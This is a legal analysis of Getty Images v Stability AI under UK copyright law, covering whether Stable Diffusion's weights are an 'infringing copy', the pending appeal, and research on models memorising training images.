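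That defence did not address Getty's case, because Getty was not alleging that the model contained copies. For this part of the judgment, the judge assumed that Getty was right in law that using copied images in training could make the weights an infringing copy. She then found that Stability knew, or had reason to believe, that photographs like Getty's were protected by copyright, that the training data had been scraped from the internet without the owners' consent, and that it included pictures with Getty watermarks. Cedric Wagrez, Stability's head of data strategy, said in evidence that he understood it was "problematic" to have Getty's images in the dataset.

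Internal messages supported these findings:

- In June 2022, before the first release, Mostaque and others discussed getting "watermarks out of the dataset". The chat included a prediction that people would complain about the unpaid use of their work, and that there would be "a ton of noise" even if Stability turned out to be legally in the clear.
- On 4 February 2023, a group including Rombach discussed removing watermarks from the training set and referred to watermarked images as "half the data".
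- Four days later, Joe Penna of Stability wrote that every model the company had in staging and development was "not releasable" because of issues including copyright. He gave replicated logos and copyrighted artworks as examples.
- In March 2023, another employee, Conner Ruhl, reported seeing "watermarks and furniture" 20% of the time.
- In April 2024, Vencu explained that web addresses with "getty" in their domain were "clearly coming from a getty website".

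The dates matter because Stability released its models at different times. Getty's letter of claim arrived in January 2023, before any of the XL models came out, so Stability almost certainly knew about the complaint when it released them. Version 2.0 came out two months before the letter. For that release, the June 2022 chat is the most useful of these messages, together with what Stability already knew about the LAION data. The 2024 message came too late to show what Stability knew at either release, but it suggests that Getty's images were easy to identify from their addresses.

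None of the messages amounts to an admission that the model was an infringing copy. In the June chat, the staff seem to have thought the law was uncertain. But the judge looked at whether Stability knew the relevant facts, and did not require it to have predicted how a court would interpret section 27. After the trial, the parties gave her an agreed summary of the steps in the claim, which indicated that Stability admitted knowledge if Getty's interpretation was right. She made findings on knowledge because she had not understood this to be Stability's position during the trial.

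Knowledge could be harder to prove against a British business that only downloaded the model. The information pages for versions 1 and 2 named the LAION dataset as the source of the training images, but the pages for the XL models did not explain how Stability had trained them. A claimant might have to rely on press coverage or send the business a warning letter.

### Which findings are binding

Under English law, a court's reasoning binds later courts only if it was necessary to the decision. The judge dismissed Getty's claim because the weights were not an infringing copy, and would have done so whatever she thought about articles, imports or knowledge. Her findings for Getty on those points therefore do not bind later courts. University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) calls the ruling on intangible articles "notable", and other judges may well follow it because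 both sides argued the point fully. Her finding that a download is an import takes up only a few sentences and depends on the ruling on intangible articles.

By contrast, the findings against Getty on the first versions and on hosted services were each a separate reason for part of the claim to fail, but they may not carry much weight in other cases. The finding on the first versions depends on the facts of one release, and the judge never heard full argument on hosted services because Getty conceded the point.

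If Getty won its appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", the court might be able to use her findings on downloads, distribution and knowledge to hold Stability liable for the downloadable versions without another trial on those facts. But Stability could still defend the result by arguing that only physical things can be articles. Popple and Acton expected it to do so, and thought the Court of Appeal might agree, particularly if it was willing to look at Hansard.

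## Whether a model trained on copied images is an infringing copy

Getty had won the argument about articles and imports, and the judge had found that Stability knew what was in its training data. The claim failed because Getty could not show that the model's weights were an "infringing copy" of its photographs. The judge decided that an infringing copy must be a copy or have contained one at some point, and that Stable Diffusion met neither condition. The law firm Wiggin (2025) wrote that the copyright case left at the end of the trial depended on "nuanced, technical matters". Most of them concern the word "making" in section 27.

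### The steps of the test

Section 27 of the CDPA has two definitions of an infringing copy that could matter here. Under section 27(2), an article is an infringing copy if making it infringed copyright. This means UK copyright, so Getty could not use the definition after accepting that it had no evidence of training in Britain. Section 27(3) replaces the real place of making with an imaginary one, and a court can apply it in four steps:

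1. Identify the article. Getty chose the model weights.
2. Ask whether anyone has imported it into the UK or proposes to. The judge held that downloads to British computers were imports.
3. Imagine that whoever made the article had made it in the UK.
4. Ask whether making it there would have infringed copyright in the work in question.

A pirate disc pressed abroad is a simple case because making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Pressing the disc puts the recording on it, so making the article and copying the work are a single act.

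To train a model, a developer first copies the photographs and then uses those copies to adjust the weights. If "making" the weights covers this whole process, making them in Britain would have meant copying Getty's photographs in Britain. If it covers only producing the file of weights, making that file can infringe only if the file is itself a copy of a photograph.

Even on the wider meaning, Getty would still have to get through the fourth step, where one of the Act's exceptions might apply.

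A court also has to take that step separately for each work, since an infringing copy is always a copy of a particular work. On Getty's argument, one file of weights would be an infringing copy of every copyright photograph in the training data, perhaps millions of them. The trial used sample works to keep this manageable, and Getty did not succeed on all of them. The High Court found that Getty had not proved it owned the copyright in two photographs of storm clouds over the Gabba, an Australian cricket ground. According to Getty's records, the photographer joined the company Getty named as his employer several years before that company existed.

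Getty could sue over photographs it holds under licence only if the licence was exclusive. The judge examined a sample of the licences and held that seven were exclusive and seven were not. Her findings apply to all the other licences in the same groups. Even if Getty won on section 27(3), therefore, its claim would not cover its whole collection.

### What each side meant by "making"

Getty argued that making the weights meant training them. Both sides accepted that this requires repeatedly exposing the weights to the training data, which, in Getty's words, "fundamentally alters" them. Exposure requires copies, and storing an unlicensed copy of a photograph in Britain can infringe under section 17, which, Getty pointed out, also covers transient copies. Getty therefore argued that if the training had taken place in Britain, making the weights would have been an infringement, and that this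 is enough under section 27(3) even if the finished model contains no copies.

Stability called this interpretation "exorbitant" and said that the model, trained in the United States, had "never had the slightest acquaintance with a UK Copyright Work". The place of training can't be an answer by itself, because section 27(3) exists to deal with things made abroad. A disc pressed in Ohio, for example, has no connection with Britain until someone ships it there. Stability's better argument was that an infringing copy must be a reproduction of the work, and that the weights contain no photographs when they arrive, unlike a disc, which contains the music.

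By closing submissions, the disagreement had narrowed to whether an article could be an infringing copy if it was made using infringing copies but had never contained one. Getty had described Stability as arguing that an article must continue to hold a copy, but the judge said this description was wrong. Stability accepted that even a momentary copy could be enough, as long as the article had contained one at some point.

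A few examples show how far apart the two interpretations are:

| Article brought into Britain | Has it ever held a copy of the photographs? | On Getty's reading | On Stability's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A book of the photographs, printed abroad without permission | Yes | Infringing copy | Infringing copy |
| A hard drive containing the downloaded training images | Yes | Infringing copy | Infringing copy |
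| Model weights that store none of the images | No | Infringing copy | Not an infringing copy |
| A spreadsheet of the average brightness of each photograph, calculated from unlicensed copies | No | Apparently an infringing copy | Not an infringing copy |

The spreadsheet is a difficult case for Getty because few people would call it a copy of anything, yet it seems to meet Getty's version of the test, since someone had to copy the photographs to calculate the figures. Getty could correctly reply that a model depends on the photographs far more and can compete with them, but it is hard to find a test based on dependence or competition in the words of section 27. The weights are a difficult case for Stability because its reading would let a developer copy millions of photographs to make a valuable product and then import that product freely.

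The parties offered the judge analogies, most of them from Stability. She found them controversial and of no real help, and kept to the facts about Stable Diffusion.

### What the weights contain

The High Court recorded that Getty did not claim that Stable Diffusion's weights included or comprised a reproduction of any of its works, or that the training had given priority to any particular one. Getty argued that it did not need to show any of this. The judge added that there was no evidence that the model had memorised a Getty work or that any image had been derived from one. She had said at the start that she would not consider issues Getty had abandoned, so this remark probably does not cover the images Getty had put forward for its abandoned outputs claim.

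The concession fits the technical evidence of Stability's expert, Thomas Brox, which Getty did not challenge. Brox explained that a diffusion model learns the statistics of patterns associated with the words in captions. If the training data includes many pictures captioned "lighthouse", the model learns what such pictures tend to look like and generates a new one by sampling from what it has learned.

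He supported this with a comparison of sizes. The LAION-5B dataset takes up about 220 terabytes once someone has downloaded the pictures, whereas the weights for versions 1.1 to 1.4 are a single file of 3.44 gigabytes. The dataset is about 64,000 times larger, a difference that Brox rounded to five orders of magnitude. It lists 5.85 billion pairs of images and captions, so the average is easy to work out:

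3.44 billion bytes ÷ 5.85 billion pairs ≈ 0.59 bytes per pair

The model file has, on average, fewer than three bytes for each picture, and an ordinary digital image uses three bytes to record the colour of a single pixel. The average picture in the downloaded dataset takes up about 38,000 bytes.

Using the whole dataset slightly exaggerates the contrast, because the developers trained the models on subsets of it that together contain about 3 billion pairs. With that figure, the average rises to about 1.15 bytes, which is still less than half a pixel.

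The calculation shows that the weights are too small to be a compressed archive of the whole training set. They could still contain copies of some pictures, because the space need not be divided equally. If the file held nothing else, it would have room for about 91,000 complete pictures at 38,000 bytes each, or one in every 64,000 of the training set, and heavier compression would fit in more. The experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images nearly identical to ones in its training data, so comparing sizes could not have settled whether it held a particular Getty photograph.

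Getty's concession settled the point for this case. The judge also relied on the experts' joint statement that the weights "do not directly store the pixel values associated with billions of training images". That statement is about direct storage of the training images in bulk, so on its own it would not rule out a few images being encoded in some other form.

TechnoLlama, which agreed with the ruling, concluded that in practice a claimant has to show that the model memorised the claimant's own work, not just that models can memorise works. Getty can no longer try this in the present case. Carpmaels & Ransford's *Getty v Stability AI* (2026) explains that Getty did not dispute the point at trial, so the appeal does not cover it.

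### The PlayStation case

The closest earlier authority was a video game case, *Kabushiki Kaisha Sony Computer Entertainment Inc v Ball & Ors* (*Sony v Ball*). Laddie (2004) had to decide whether a memory chip could be an infringing copy when it held copied data for only a fraction of a second. Both Getty and Stability relied on the case.

Gaynor David Ball sold the Messiah 2, a chip that fitted inside Sony's PlayStation 2 console. Sony's game discs carried hidden codes that ordinary copying equipment did not record, and the console would not play a disc without them. The Messiah 2 made the console play pirated discs, as well as genuine games that Sony had made for other regions. Under section 296 of the CDPA as it then stood, a trader was liable for selling such a device if he knew, or had reason to believe, that people would use it to make infringing copies.

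The Messiah 2 did not copy discs. When someone played a game, the console read data from the disc into its random access memory (RAM), where each piece stayed for a fraction of a second. Ball's barrister accepted that this was copying, and that it infringed copyright if the player had no licence, but he argued that the copy was too brief for the chip holding it to count as an "article". He accepted that a chip designed to keep the data permanently would be an infringing copy, and so would an erasable one, even if someone wiped it within a second. He could not say how long a copy had to last for the chip to qualify.

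Laddie rejected the argument. He found that the RAM chip was an article throughout, and that it was an infringing copy while it contained the game data. Since section 17 treats making a transient copy as copying, he saw no reason why the chip containing that copy should fall outside section 27.

He explained that the chip was "only an infringing article for a short time". An article becomes infringing, he wrote, "because of the manner in which it is made", and "retention as a copy is no part of the definition".

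Getty relied on his remarks about manner and retention. If the test is how an article is made, and the article need not keep the copy, then it should not matter that Stable Diffusion's weights hold no photographs. Getty did see one difference, which was that the RAM chip existed before any game data reached it, whereas the photographs were copied while the model was being made. Getty therefore argued that the model was an infringing copy "as soon as it is made".

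Stability argued that the RAM chip was an infringing copy because it had contained a copy of the game data. The judge agreed, noting that the chip was an infringing copy only while it held that data.

The case does not quite settle the question in either side's favour. Laddie's remark about retention makes most sense as a reply to an argument about how long a copy has to last. The chip had plainly held a copy, so he had no reason to consider an article that had never held one.

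In Getty's case, the nearest equivalent to the PlayStation's RAM was the memory of the graphics processors in Amazon's data centres, which briefly held the photographs during training. On Laddie's reasoning, if those processors had been in Britain, their memory chips would have been infringing copies while they held the photographs, unless an exception applied. But nobody imported the chips, and Getty's claim was about the model's weights.

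### Why the judge agreed with Stability

The judge first considered the phrase "infringing copy". Under section 27(1), courts must interpret it "in accordance with this section", and Getty argued in opening that this left little room to consider the rest of the Act. The judge disagreed, relying on a 2018 pensions case, *G4S v G4S Trustees*, about the defined term "pensionable service". The judge in that case said the ordinary meaning of the words in a defined term can help explain its definition, because such a term is "seldom an arbitrary label". On that approach, it matters that Parliament wrote "infringing copy" rather than, say, "infringing product".

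Section 17 also defines "copy" for the purposes of the Act. The judge had already used this section in Getty's favour when she decided that an electronic file could be an article. Here it helped Stability, because if an infringing copy takes its meaning from section 17, it can be electronic and very short-lived, but it has to reproduce the work.

The judge held that a model that results from exposing its weights to infringing copies is not itself an infringing copy. Training on the photographs alters the weights, but the finished model stores none of the photographs. She described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". It was not enough that the copying took place while the model was being made. She called Getty's central submission "entirely misconceived" and said that the copying of photographs during development was "of no relevance".

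Getty's argument about transient copies also failed. The judge accepted that an infringing copy need not *continue* to hold a copy, but thought "continue" implied that it must have held one at some stage. Getty also relied on section 27(6), which lists further things that count as infringing copies, but she found no support for Getty's case there.

The remaining question was what "making" meant. The judge distinguished creating the weights from producing a record of them. She regarded training, which is how developers arrive at the weights, as the creation of information. In her view, making an intangible article means producing the record of that information, because the record is what comes into the UK.

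In practice, the test moves only the last step to Britain. Writing out the 3.44-gigabyte file of finished weights on a computer in London would produce a very long list of numbers that reproduces none of Getty's photographs, so it would not infringe copyright in any of them. The earlier downloading and storing of the photographs does not count as making the file, and the test treats it as still happening in the United States. Carpmaels & Ransford object that making the model includes these earlier steps, just as making a cake includes mixing the ingredients as well as taking the sponge out of the oven. Getty's appeal challenges this part of the ruling.

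The judge's interpretation also applies to models trained in the UK, because she held that the article must be a copy under section 27(2) as well as section 27(3). Suppose a company trains a model in Manchester on unlicensed photographs, and the final weights contain none of them. The company may be liable for the copying it did during training, but the weights are not an infringing copy, so another business that sells them does not commit secondary infringement.

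The ruling is therefore more about what a model is than about where its developer trained it. Location matters so much because a copyright owner can sue in the UK over training in Manchester, but if the training took place in Virginia, the weights may be the only thing UK law could apply to.

### Copying abroad and importing the results

Getty's barrister, Lindsay Lane, also argued from the purpose of the Act. She stressed that copyright owners need a way to stop people who copy works abroad and bring the results to Britain.

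The judge replied that the Act protects copyright owners against infringement that involves copying. If a model is not an infringing copy, she said, Parliament cannot have intended section 27 to cover it, and importing it is outside the policy of the Act. This reply depends on her earlier reading of the wording, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who reads the wording differently. It does show that she thought the import rule was meant to keep out copies made abroad, but not other products, even if nobody could have made them without copying.

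Sony had made a similar complaint about evasion in the PlayStation case. Ball claimed that he exported about 90% of his chips. Any copying by his foreign customers took place in consoles abroad, which nobody suggested would come back to Britain, so the copies in the consoles' memory were not infringing copies under section 27. Sony's barrister said that this would let a trader run "a coach and horses" through the law by selling only to foreign customers. He proposed a different interpretation but admitted that it stretched the statutory language.

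Laddie refused to adopt Sony's interpretation because it would have meant ignoring words in the original section 296. "For better or worse", he wrote, the section depended on whether the trader knew or believed that people would use the device to infringe copyright. Parliament had since amended the Act, and he thought the amendments had largely filled any gap.

The comparison with Stable Diffusion is inexact because Ball's chips left Britain, while the weights came in, which is the situation section 27(3) was written for. But Laddie kept to the definition even though this left a gap that a trader could exploit from Britain, which gives some support to the judge's caution.

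The UK's narrow exception for text and data mining protects photographers well, on paper, against commercial training. But TechnoLlama pointed out that developers respond by training elsewhere, which leaves no copying in Britain for photographers to sue over. The blog said that no AI developer was training in the UK at all, which is probably too strong, and it gave no evidence. Still, developers do have an incentive to train abroad, and the High Court's interpretation of section 27 strengthens it. A developer that trains abroad can also offer the weights for download in Britain without committing secondary infringement, as long as the weights have never contained a copy of the photographs.

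## The appeal and the case against the High Court's reading

That incentive will last only while the High Court's reading of section 27 stands, and Getty has asked the Court of Appeal to reject that reading. The Court of Appeal does not have to follow the High Court's decision or the earlier High Court cases that both sides cite, including *Sony v Ball*. It heard the case in the week of 9 November 2026 and had not published a judgment by 6 December. Popple and Acton wrote that appeal decisions currently come one to two months after the hearing, so this one may arrive around the turn of the year.

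### Permission to appeal

A losing party needs permission to appeal, which requires either a real prospect of success or some other compelling reason for a higher court to hear the case. Smith thought Getty had shown both. In November 2025 she had called its central submission "entirely misconceived", but six weeks later she accepted that reasonable lawyers might differ about it. These remarks are compatible, because a judge can be sure of her answer and still think the question arguable. The later remark is probably the better guide to how open the question is.

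The judge did not identify the arguments she thought might persuade another court. According to the High Court transcript, she did not necessarily accept that every ground had a real prospect of success, but saw no reason to "salami-slice" them. She also said little about the consequences, but agreed with Getty that the point could have "far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and for software more generally. Getty's argument could affect other software because it depends on how a product was made rather than what it contains, and programmers copy many kinds of material while writing programs.

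In *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*, a post for The IPKat, Fairhurst (2026) doubted her description of the appeal as a pure question of law, because the question also rests on complicated findings of fact and on Getty's concessions about what the weights contain. He is right that the question takes this form only because Getty conceded that Stable Diffusion holds no copies of its photographs. Slaughter and May, in *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal*, thought Getty probably could not reopen that point.

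Stability also wanted to appeal, against the trade mark findings, but Smith refused permission. In two of its three main grounds, Stability challenged her findings of fact about what had happened in the UK, which she said were "neither wrong nor rationally insupportable". The third concerned the average consumer, the imaginary customer whose perspective a court uses to judge a trade mark. Stability argued that most people who saw a watermark on a generated picture would throw the picture away, so they were not viewing the watermark as consumers. Smith replied that Stability had no evidence for this. A watermark both spoils an unlicensed picture and identifies its owner, and she saw no reason why a consumer could not respond to both.

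Stability could still take the request directly to the Court of Appeal. Popple and Acton saw reasons for it to hesitate, because its grounds were limited and it might prefer to avoid an appeal ruling on trade marks in AI output. A successful request would also have made the court consider whether Getty could revive its failed claim that the watermarks damaged the reputation of its marks.

Getty had a strong financial reason to appeal. CMS reported that the judge ordered Getty to pay 69.4% of Stability's costs, with £4,395,656.89 due as an interim payment. According to Slaughter and May, Getty had reportedly spent around £7 million of its own by then. Getty accepted that it owed Stability's costs on the copyright claims, including the one now under appeal, so a successful appeal might lead the court to revisit part of the costs order.

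### What the Court of Appeal has to decide

Getty's grounds of appeal, which Popple and Acton set out in January, all challenge the judge's conclusion that an "infringing copy" must itself be a copy. Getty says the judge added this requirement to a definition that does not contain it, misunderstood the word "making", considered the finished model but not its development, misapplied two earlier cases, and gave too little weight to the purpose of the Act. Pinsent Masons described the hearing as Getty's attempt to have Stability found liable for infringing its copyright in the UK.

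Stability answered that any extension of the law is a matter for Parliament. The BPI, which represents the British record industry, intervened in the appeal and warned about developers moving their training offshore. Record companies have the same interest as Getty because section 27 is not limited to photographs.

Stability could argue again that an "article" has to be a physical thing without bringing its own appeal. It could do so in a respondent's notice, the document in which the winning side gives extra reasons for upholding the result. Popple and Acton thought the court might well decide that Parliament had meant to deal with intangible infringement through the primary infringement rules. Getty could then lose without the court settling what "infringing copy" means.

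### The wording of the definition

Getty's best argument rests on the wording of section 27(3), which makes an imported article an infringing copy if "its making" in the UK would have infringed copyright. The section does not expressly require the article to reproduce anything, and Parliament could easily have written "if it is a copy of the work and its making would have infringed". The judgment quotes Lord Nicholls, who explained in an earlier case that courts give priority to the words of a statute because citizens should be able to "rely on what they read in an Act of Parliament".

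Stability can rely on the same passage. A business owner who read sections 22 and 23 would learn that importing an "infringing copy" is risky, and would probably take that term to mean a copy of something. Stability can also cite the definition of copying in section 17, which applies throughout the Part of the Act containing section 27.

Getty replies that "infringing copy" has its own definition, which the general meaning of "copy" should not override. *G4S v G4S Trustees*, the pensions case that the judge relied on, gives Getty some support, because the judge in that case also wrote that "ultimately what I have to construe are the words of the definition". If the definition of "infringing copy" is clear, there is less reason to look at the ordinary meaning of "copy", but the phrase "its making" in that definition is not clear enough to settle the matter by itself.

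Getty also complains that the judge's reasoning was circular. She wrote that section 27 is not concerned with a process that ends in an article "which is not itself an infringing copy", but whether the article is an infringing copy was the question she had to answer. The sentence is circular if read alone, but it only applies a conclusion she had already drawn from section 17, that an infringing copy must be a copy. The complaint therefore succeeds only if Getty is right about section 17.

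Carpmaels & Ransford rely heavily on the word "also" in section 27(3), which states when an article is "also" an infringing copy. They take this to mean that imports have a separate definition of equal standing, under which the process of making matters whether or not the article ever contained the work. This is one of the weaker criticisms. The word does show that section 27(3) adds something to section 27(2), but the addition is the assumption that the article was made in the UK. Both subsections use the phrase "its making", and "also" does not explain what that phrase means.

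Section 56 gives Getty a better textual point. If someone buys an electronic copy of a work and keeps an adaptation, such as a translation, after passing the copy on, the Act treats that adaptation as an infringing copy. Parliament therefore applied the term to things other than straightforward reproductions. Stability could answer that Parliament needed a special rule to do so, and that a translation still contains the substance of the original, whereas Getty concedes that the weights contain none of its photographs.

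### When the making happens

The judge separated creating the weights from producing a record of them, and held that only the second counts as "making". The idea behind this is sensible. Suppose a novelist photocopies several library books without permission while researching a novel. The photocopying may infringe copyright, but the printer only makes the article, using information that the research produced. If the novel takes nothing from those books, few people would say that the printer infringed copyright again by printing it.

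The distinction is much harder to apply to a neural network. Training software adjusts the weights after every batch of images, and a computer can only adjust numbers it has stored. So an electronic record of the weights exists from the first batch to the last, and the software rewrites it while copies of the photographs are in the processors' memory. On that account, producing the record and training the model are the same activity. Getty made a version of this point at trial when it said the copying "coincides with" the making of the model.

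Stability would reply that the file people download is created at the end of training, when someone saves the finished weights and publishes them. The photographs are not used in that step. This answer is workable, but it makes liability depend on separating the last save from all the earlier ones. Carpmaels & Ransford, who call training "parasitic" on the reproduction of copyright works, regard the narrow reading of "making" as the court's main error.

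The same difficulty affects the judge's remark that Stable Diffusion had "never" stored a copy. She tied this to the model's "final iteration", and Getty's ground of appeal is that she should have considered its development as well. Stability accepted that an article can become an infringing copy by holding a copy briefly. If the weights could reproduce a particular photograph halfway through training, and later batches erased it, a court would have to decide whether the half-trained and finished weights are the same article. The trial court did not have to answer this because there was no evidence that it had happened to any of Getty's photographs, and the ground may fail for the same reason.

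### Laddie's remark about retention

Getty also says that the judge misapplied *Sony v Ball*, the PlayStation case, in which Laddie wrote that "retention as a copy is no part of the definition". But a few sentences earlier he had written that the definition "points to the instant of making of the copy as crucial". Because he was referring to the making of a *copy*, the remark about retention is less useful to Getty.

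Laddie's remark in the PlayStation case could help Getty, but Getty's appeal doesn't depend on it. Laddie was deciding a different question, so the Court of Appeal could treat the case as irrelevant and still accept Getty's reading of section 27.

### The purpose of the import rule

According to Carpmaels & Ransford, the High Court prioritised limiting the scope of secondary infringement, and in doing so exposed a gap in the protection the import rule gives copyright owners.

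The judge's own reasoning strengthens this criticism. When she decided that an article could be intangible, she relied heavily on the Act's purpose and quoted Lord Bingham's statement that nobody else may for a season "reap what the copyright owner has sown". A developer that trains on millions of unlicensed photographs and then sells a picture generator comes very close to doing that. Yet a few paragraphs later, when the Act's purpose would have helped Getty, she gave it much less weight.

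Defenders of the High Court's reading could point to the first half of Lord Bingham's statement, which describes the owner's right as an exclusive right "to copy that work". Copyright has never covered every benefit of a work. A photographer can learn from Getty's pictures how to light a football match and then compete with Getty. On this view, the Act is meant to cover a pirated file in the cloud, which contains the work, but not the model weights, which do not. However, the photographer does not have to make unlicensed copies to learn, as Stability's developers did to train the model.

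Stability's argument about Parliament relies on the principle that courts may not fill gaps Parliament left. Getty would reply that it is asking the court to apply words already in section 27. Whether there is a gap depends on what "making" means, so Parliament's role can't settle the case for either side. It does give a cautious court a reason to leave a decision with such large economic effects to politicians.

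The BPI is right that developers have an incentive to train offshore, but a win for Getty might not remove it. Some developers would probably stop offering downloads and provide only hosted services from abroad rather than move training to Britain, where they would also face a claim for primary infringement.

### How far Getty's reading would go

Popple and Acton expected the Court of Appeal to consider the wider effects of calling something an infringing copy when it is not a copy. They suggested that secondary infringement could then cover any article produced with the benefit of an infringing work "anywhere in the process", if the other requirements were met. Liability would extend to third parties who deal in the article but had no part in making it.

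Film editors often cut scenes to an existing recording, called a temp track, until the composer has written the score. Suppose an editor in Los Angeles uses an unlicensed song in this way, and none of it remains in the finished film. Because the editor copied the song in the course of making the film, the film might be an infringing copy of the song on Getty's reading. A British company that sold the film on disc could then be liable if it knew about the temp track. Very few people would think that section 27 was meant to cover such a sale.

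One limit is the knowledge requirement, which would protect most businesses that had no idea how a product was made, but not the British distributor who had read an interview with the editor.

At trial, Getty suggested another possible limit by arguing that Stable Diffusion could not have been made without the infringing copies. A film can be made without a particular temp track, so a necessity test would exclude that example. But Getty would struggle to meet the test, because section 27 applies to one photograph at a time, and the developers could have left out any one of Getty's and still made nearly the same model. Getty would have to persuade the court to consider the photographs together, which the wording does not obviously allow.

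The most promising limit is to require that the copying was a step in producing the article. Training software reads copies of the photographs and calculates the weights from them, whereas nobody produces the finished film from the temp track. This test would cover the weights and exclude most incidental copying. It would still cover some products that seem harmless, such as a table of statistics calculated from unlicensed pictures.

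Of these limits, only knowledge appears in the Act. Getty's main complaint is that the judge added a requirement to section 27, but the Court of Appeal would probably have to add a different one to keep Getty's own reading within reasonable bounds. That seems the best reason to uphold the High Court. However, it rests on policy as much as on language, and Popple and Acton noted that the Court of Appeal is currently fairly friendly to intellectual property owners and willing to make big decisions.

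### If Getty wins

A win on the meaning of "infringing copy" would not be enough for Getty to succeed, even with the judge's findings on downloads, distribution and knowledge. Several things would still need an answer, either from the Court of Appeal or from the High Court if the appeal judges sent the case back:

- **Would training in Britain have infringed?** Slaughter and May point out that the court would have to decide whether making Stable Diffusion in the UK would have infringed Getty's copyright. Carpmaels & Ransford write that the judge acknowledged this, but she went no further than saying that the process "may involve acts of infringement". Stability could also try to rely on the exceptions for temporary copies and for data mining.
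- **Which photographs does the claim cover?** Getty had abandoned four of its 17 main sample works by the end of the trial and failed to prove that it owned two more. Stability also denied that the samples were representative, or that the court could use them to reach conclusions about the rest of Getty's collection.
- **What should Stability have to do or pay?** CMS mentioned an injunction against distributing the model in the UK and damages. Popple and Acton noted that the trial had not explored the consequences of liability in much depth.

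The first question might matter more than the appeal itself. To decide whether a hypothetical training run in Britain would have infringed copyright, a court has to consider the same law that applies to a real one. Getty could therefore get a ruling on the issue it abandoned in June 2025, and every company that trains models in Britain would have to take that ruling into account.

The practical effect on Stability might be modest. Smith said in December 2025, when dealing with the trade mark order, that all versions of the relevant models had been retired. CMS took this to mean versions 1 and 2. An injunction against offering an old model for download would achieve little if the developer has already withdrawn it. Damages for the earlier downloads, perhaps millions of them, could matter more. The judge also found that people in Britain had probably downloaded XL Turbo under Stability's licensing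 programme, which began in December 2023, and she held Stability responsible for those downloads as well. It is unclear how a court would value them. Getty could ask for the licence fee Stability would have paid, but a licence to train in America and a licence to distribute the resulting weights in Britain could have very different prices.

The change would affect other people more. Fairhurst wrote that businesses in the UK might be unable to possess, sell, hire, advertise or distribute a model whose developer had trained it without permission or some other lawful excuse. He was writing about large language models, but the same reasoning applies to image generators. A company that had downloaded such a model years earlier would still possess it, and could become liable once a warning letter gave it the necessary knowledge.

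Models built from other models would cause further arguments. If a studio in Bristol downloads a model trained in Virginia and trains it a little more on its own licensed pictures, the new weights are a new file, and it is unclear whether "its making" includes the original training or only the studio's work. Developers also train small models on the output of larger ones, and may not use the original photographs at all. A court that adopted Getty's reading would have to decide how far back in this chain to go, and the only guidance in the Act is the word "making".

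### If Stability wins

If Stability won the appeal, the court's reasons would matter a great deal to everyone except Getty, for whom the result would be the same unless the Supreme Court agreed to hear a further appeal.

If the Court of Appeal upholds the judge on "infringing copy", lower courts will have to follow that reading, which now has only the authority of a single High Court decision. The University of London has already concluded from the case that companies can train outside the UK and "UK copyright law will not reach them". That is right about training but too broad for models, because a model that does contain copies could still be an infringing copy when someone downloads it.

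A ruling that only physical things can be articles would remove that possibility as well. When people in Britain downloaded pirated files, copyright owners would have to rely on primary infringement. Those claims have the advantage of not requiring proof of knowledge, but they also require a copy, so they would fail against weights that do not contain one.

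## Models that do contain copies of training works

Even on the High Court's reading of section 27, a photographer could win if they proved that the weights of a model available in Britain contain copies of their photographs. Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion's weights contain none of its photographs, so the court did not have to consider such a model. But researchers have recovered near-copies of training works from both image generators and language models, and a court in Munich has twice held that weights can contain copies of songs.

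### What changes when the weights hold a photograph

Suppose a developer trains a model in Virginia, and the weights encode one news photograph so fully that the model can reproduce it. On the High Court's test, producing the same finished weights file in London would copy the photograph, because section 17 covers electronic storage. The file would therefore be an infringing copy under section 27(3) even without Getty's wider reading of "making", and anyone who downloaded it in Britain would be importing it.

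A photographer might not need to rely on the import rule. If a model file contains their photograph, downloading the file to a computer in the UK copies the photograph there. That is primary infringement under section 16, which does not require proof of knowledge or depend on whether an "article" can be intangible. The Court of Appeal may yet decide the question about articles in Stability's favour.

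If the weights hold a substantial part of a photograph, and no licence or exception applies, the position in the UK would probably be as follows:

| What happens | Secondary infringement, given the necessary knowledge | Primary infringement |
|---|---|---|
| A developer offers the weights to British users for download | Yes, by distributing an infringing copy | Probably, by putting the photograph online or authorising users to copy it |
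| Someone downloads the weights at home for fun | No, because of the private-use exception | Yes, by copying |
| A design studio downloads them for its work | Yes, by importing and possessing an infringing copy | Yes, by copying |
| A provider stores them on a server in London | Yes, by importing and possessing an infringing copy | Yes, by copying |
| A provider keeps them on servers abroad | No | Not through the weights |

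The place of training would then matter much less. If the developer had trained the model in Manchester, the photographer could also sue over the copies used in training, but the claim over the weights would be the same.

The claim would cover only the works the photographer could show were in the weights. But a developer can't easily remove one photograph from a trained model, so an injunction over a single picture might stop distribution of the whole model. Blocking the prompts that produce the picture, as Stability did during Getty's case, would not help much, because the weights would stay the same and people who had already downloaded them could run them without the block.

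### How a model memorises a work

Researchers use "memorisation" to mean the encoding of a particular training work in a model's weights. The High Court judgment quotes an explanation of memorisation that both sides had agreed. A single picture normally has little effect on the weights, because the other pictures in its batch may push them in other directions, and the software does not use that picture again until it has gone through the rest of the dataset.

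A model is more likely to memorise a picture if it trains on that picture repeatedly. If the dataset lists the same picture at 500 web addresses, the picture influences the weights 500 times in every pass. Going through the whole dataset too many times has a similar effect. Outliers are most at risk of being memorised because the network cannot easily represent their patterns together with those of other pictures. It can reduce its error on an outlier by using some of its weights for that picture alone.

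Engineers call this overfitting and try to avoid it, because a model that fits its training data too closely does badly on new data. But a network can memorise some pictures while most of its weights represent general patterns, so a model that nearly always produces new images may still contain copies of a few training pictures. A photo agency's most widely published pictures would be likely candidates, since newspapers all over the world put the same photograph online.

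The weights are too small to hold the whole dataset, but a few complete pictures would take up very little of them. *GenAI Confessions* (2025), a paper on detecting which images a model was trained on, uses a set of 74 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 appears to have memorised. At 38,000 bytes each, the average size in the downloaded dataset, all 74 would take up about 2.8 megabytes, less than 0.1% of the 3.44-gigabyte model file.

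### How much researchers have recovered

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports the best-known test on image generators. Carlini and colleagues generated images with Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen, then used statistical tests to pick out those that were probably memorised. They recovered more than a hundred near-identical copies of training images, including trademarked logos and photographs of identifiable people. For example, when given the name "Ann Graham Lotz", Stable Diffusion produced a near-copy of a photograph from its training set.

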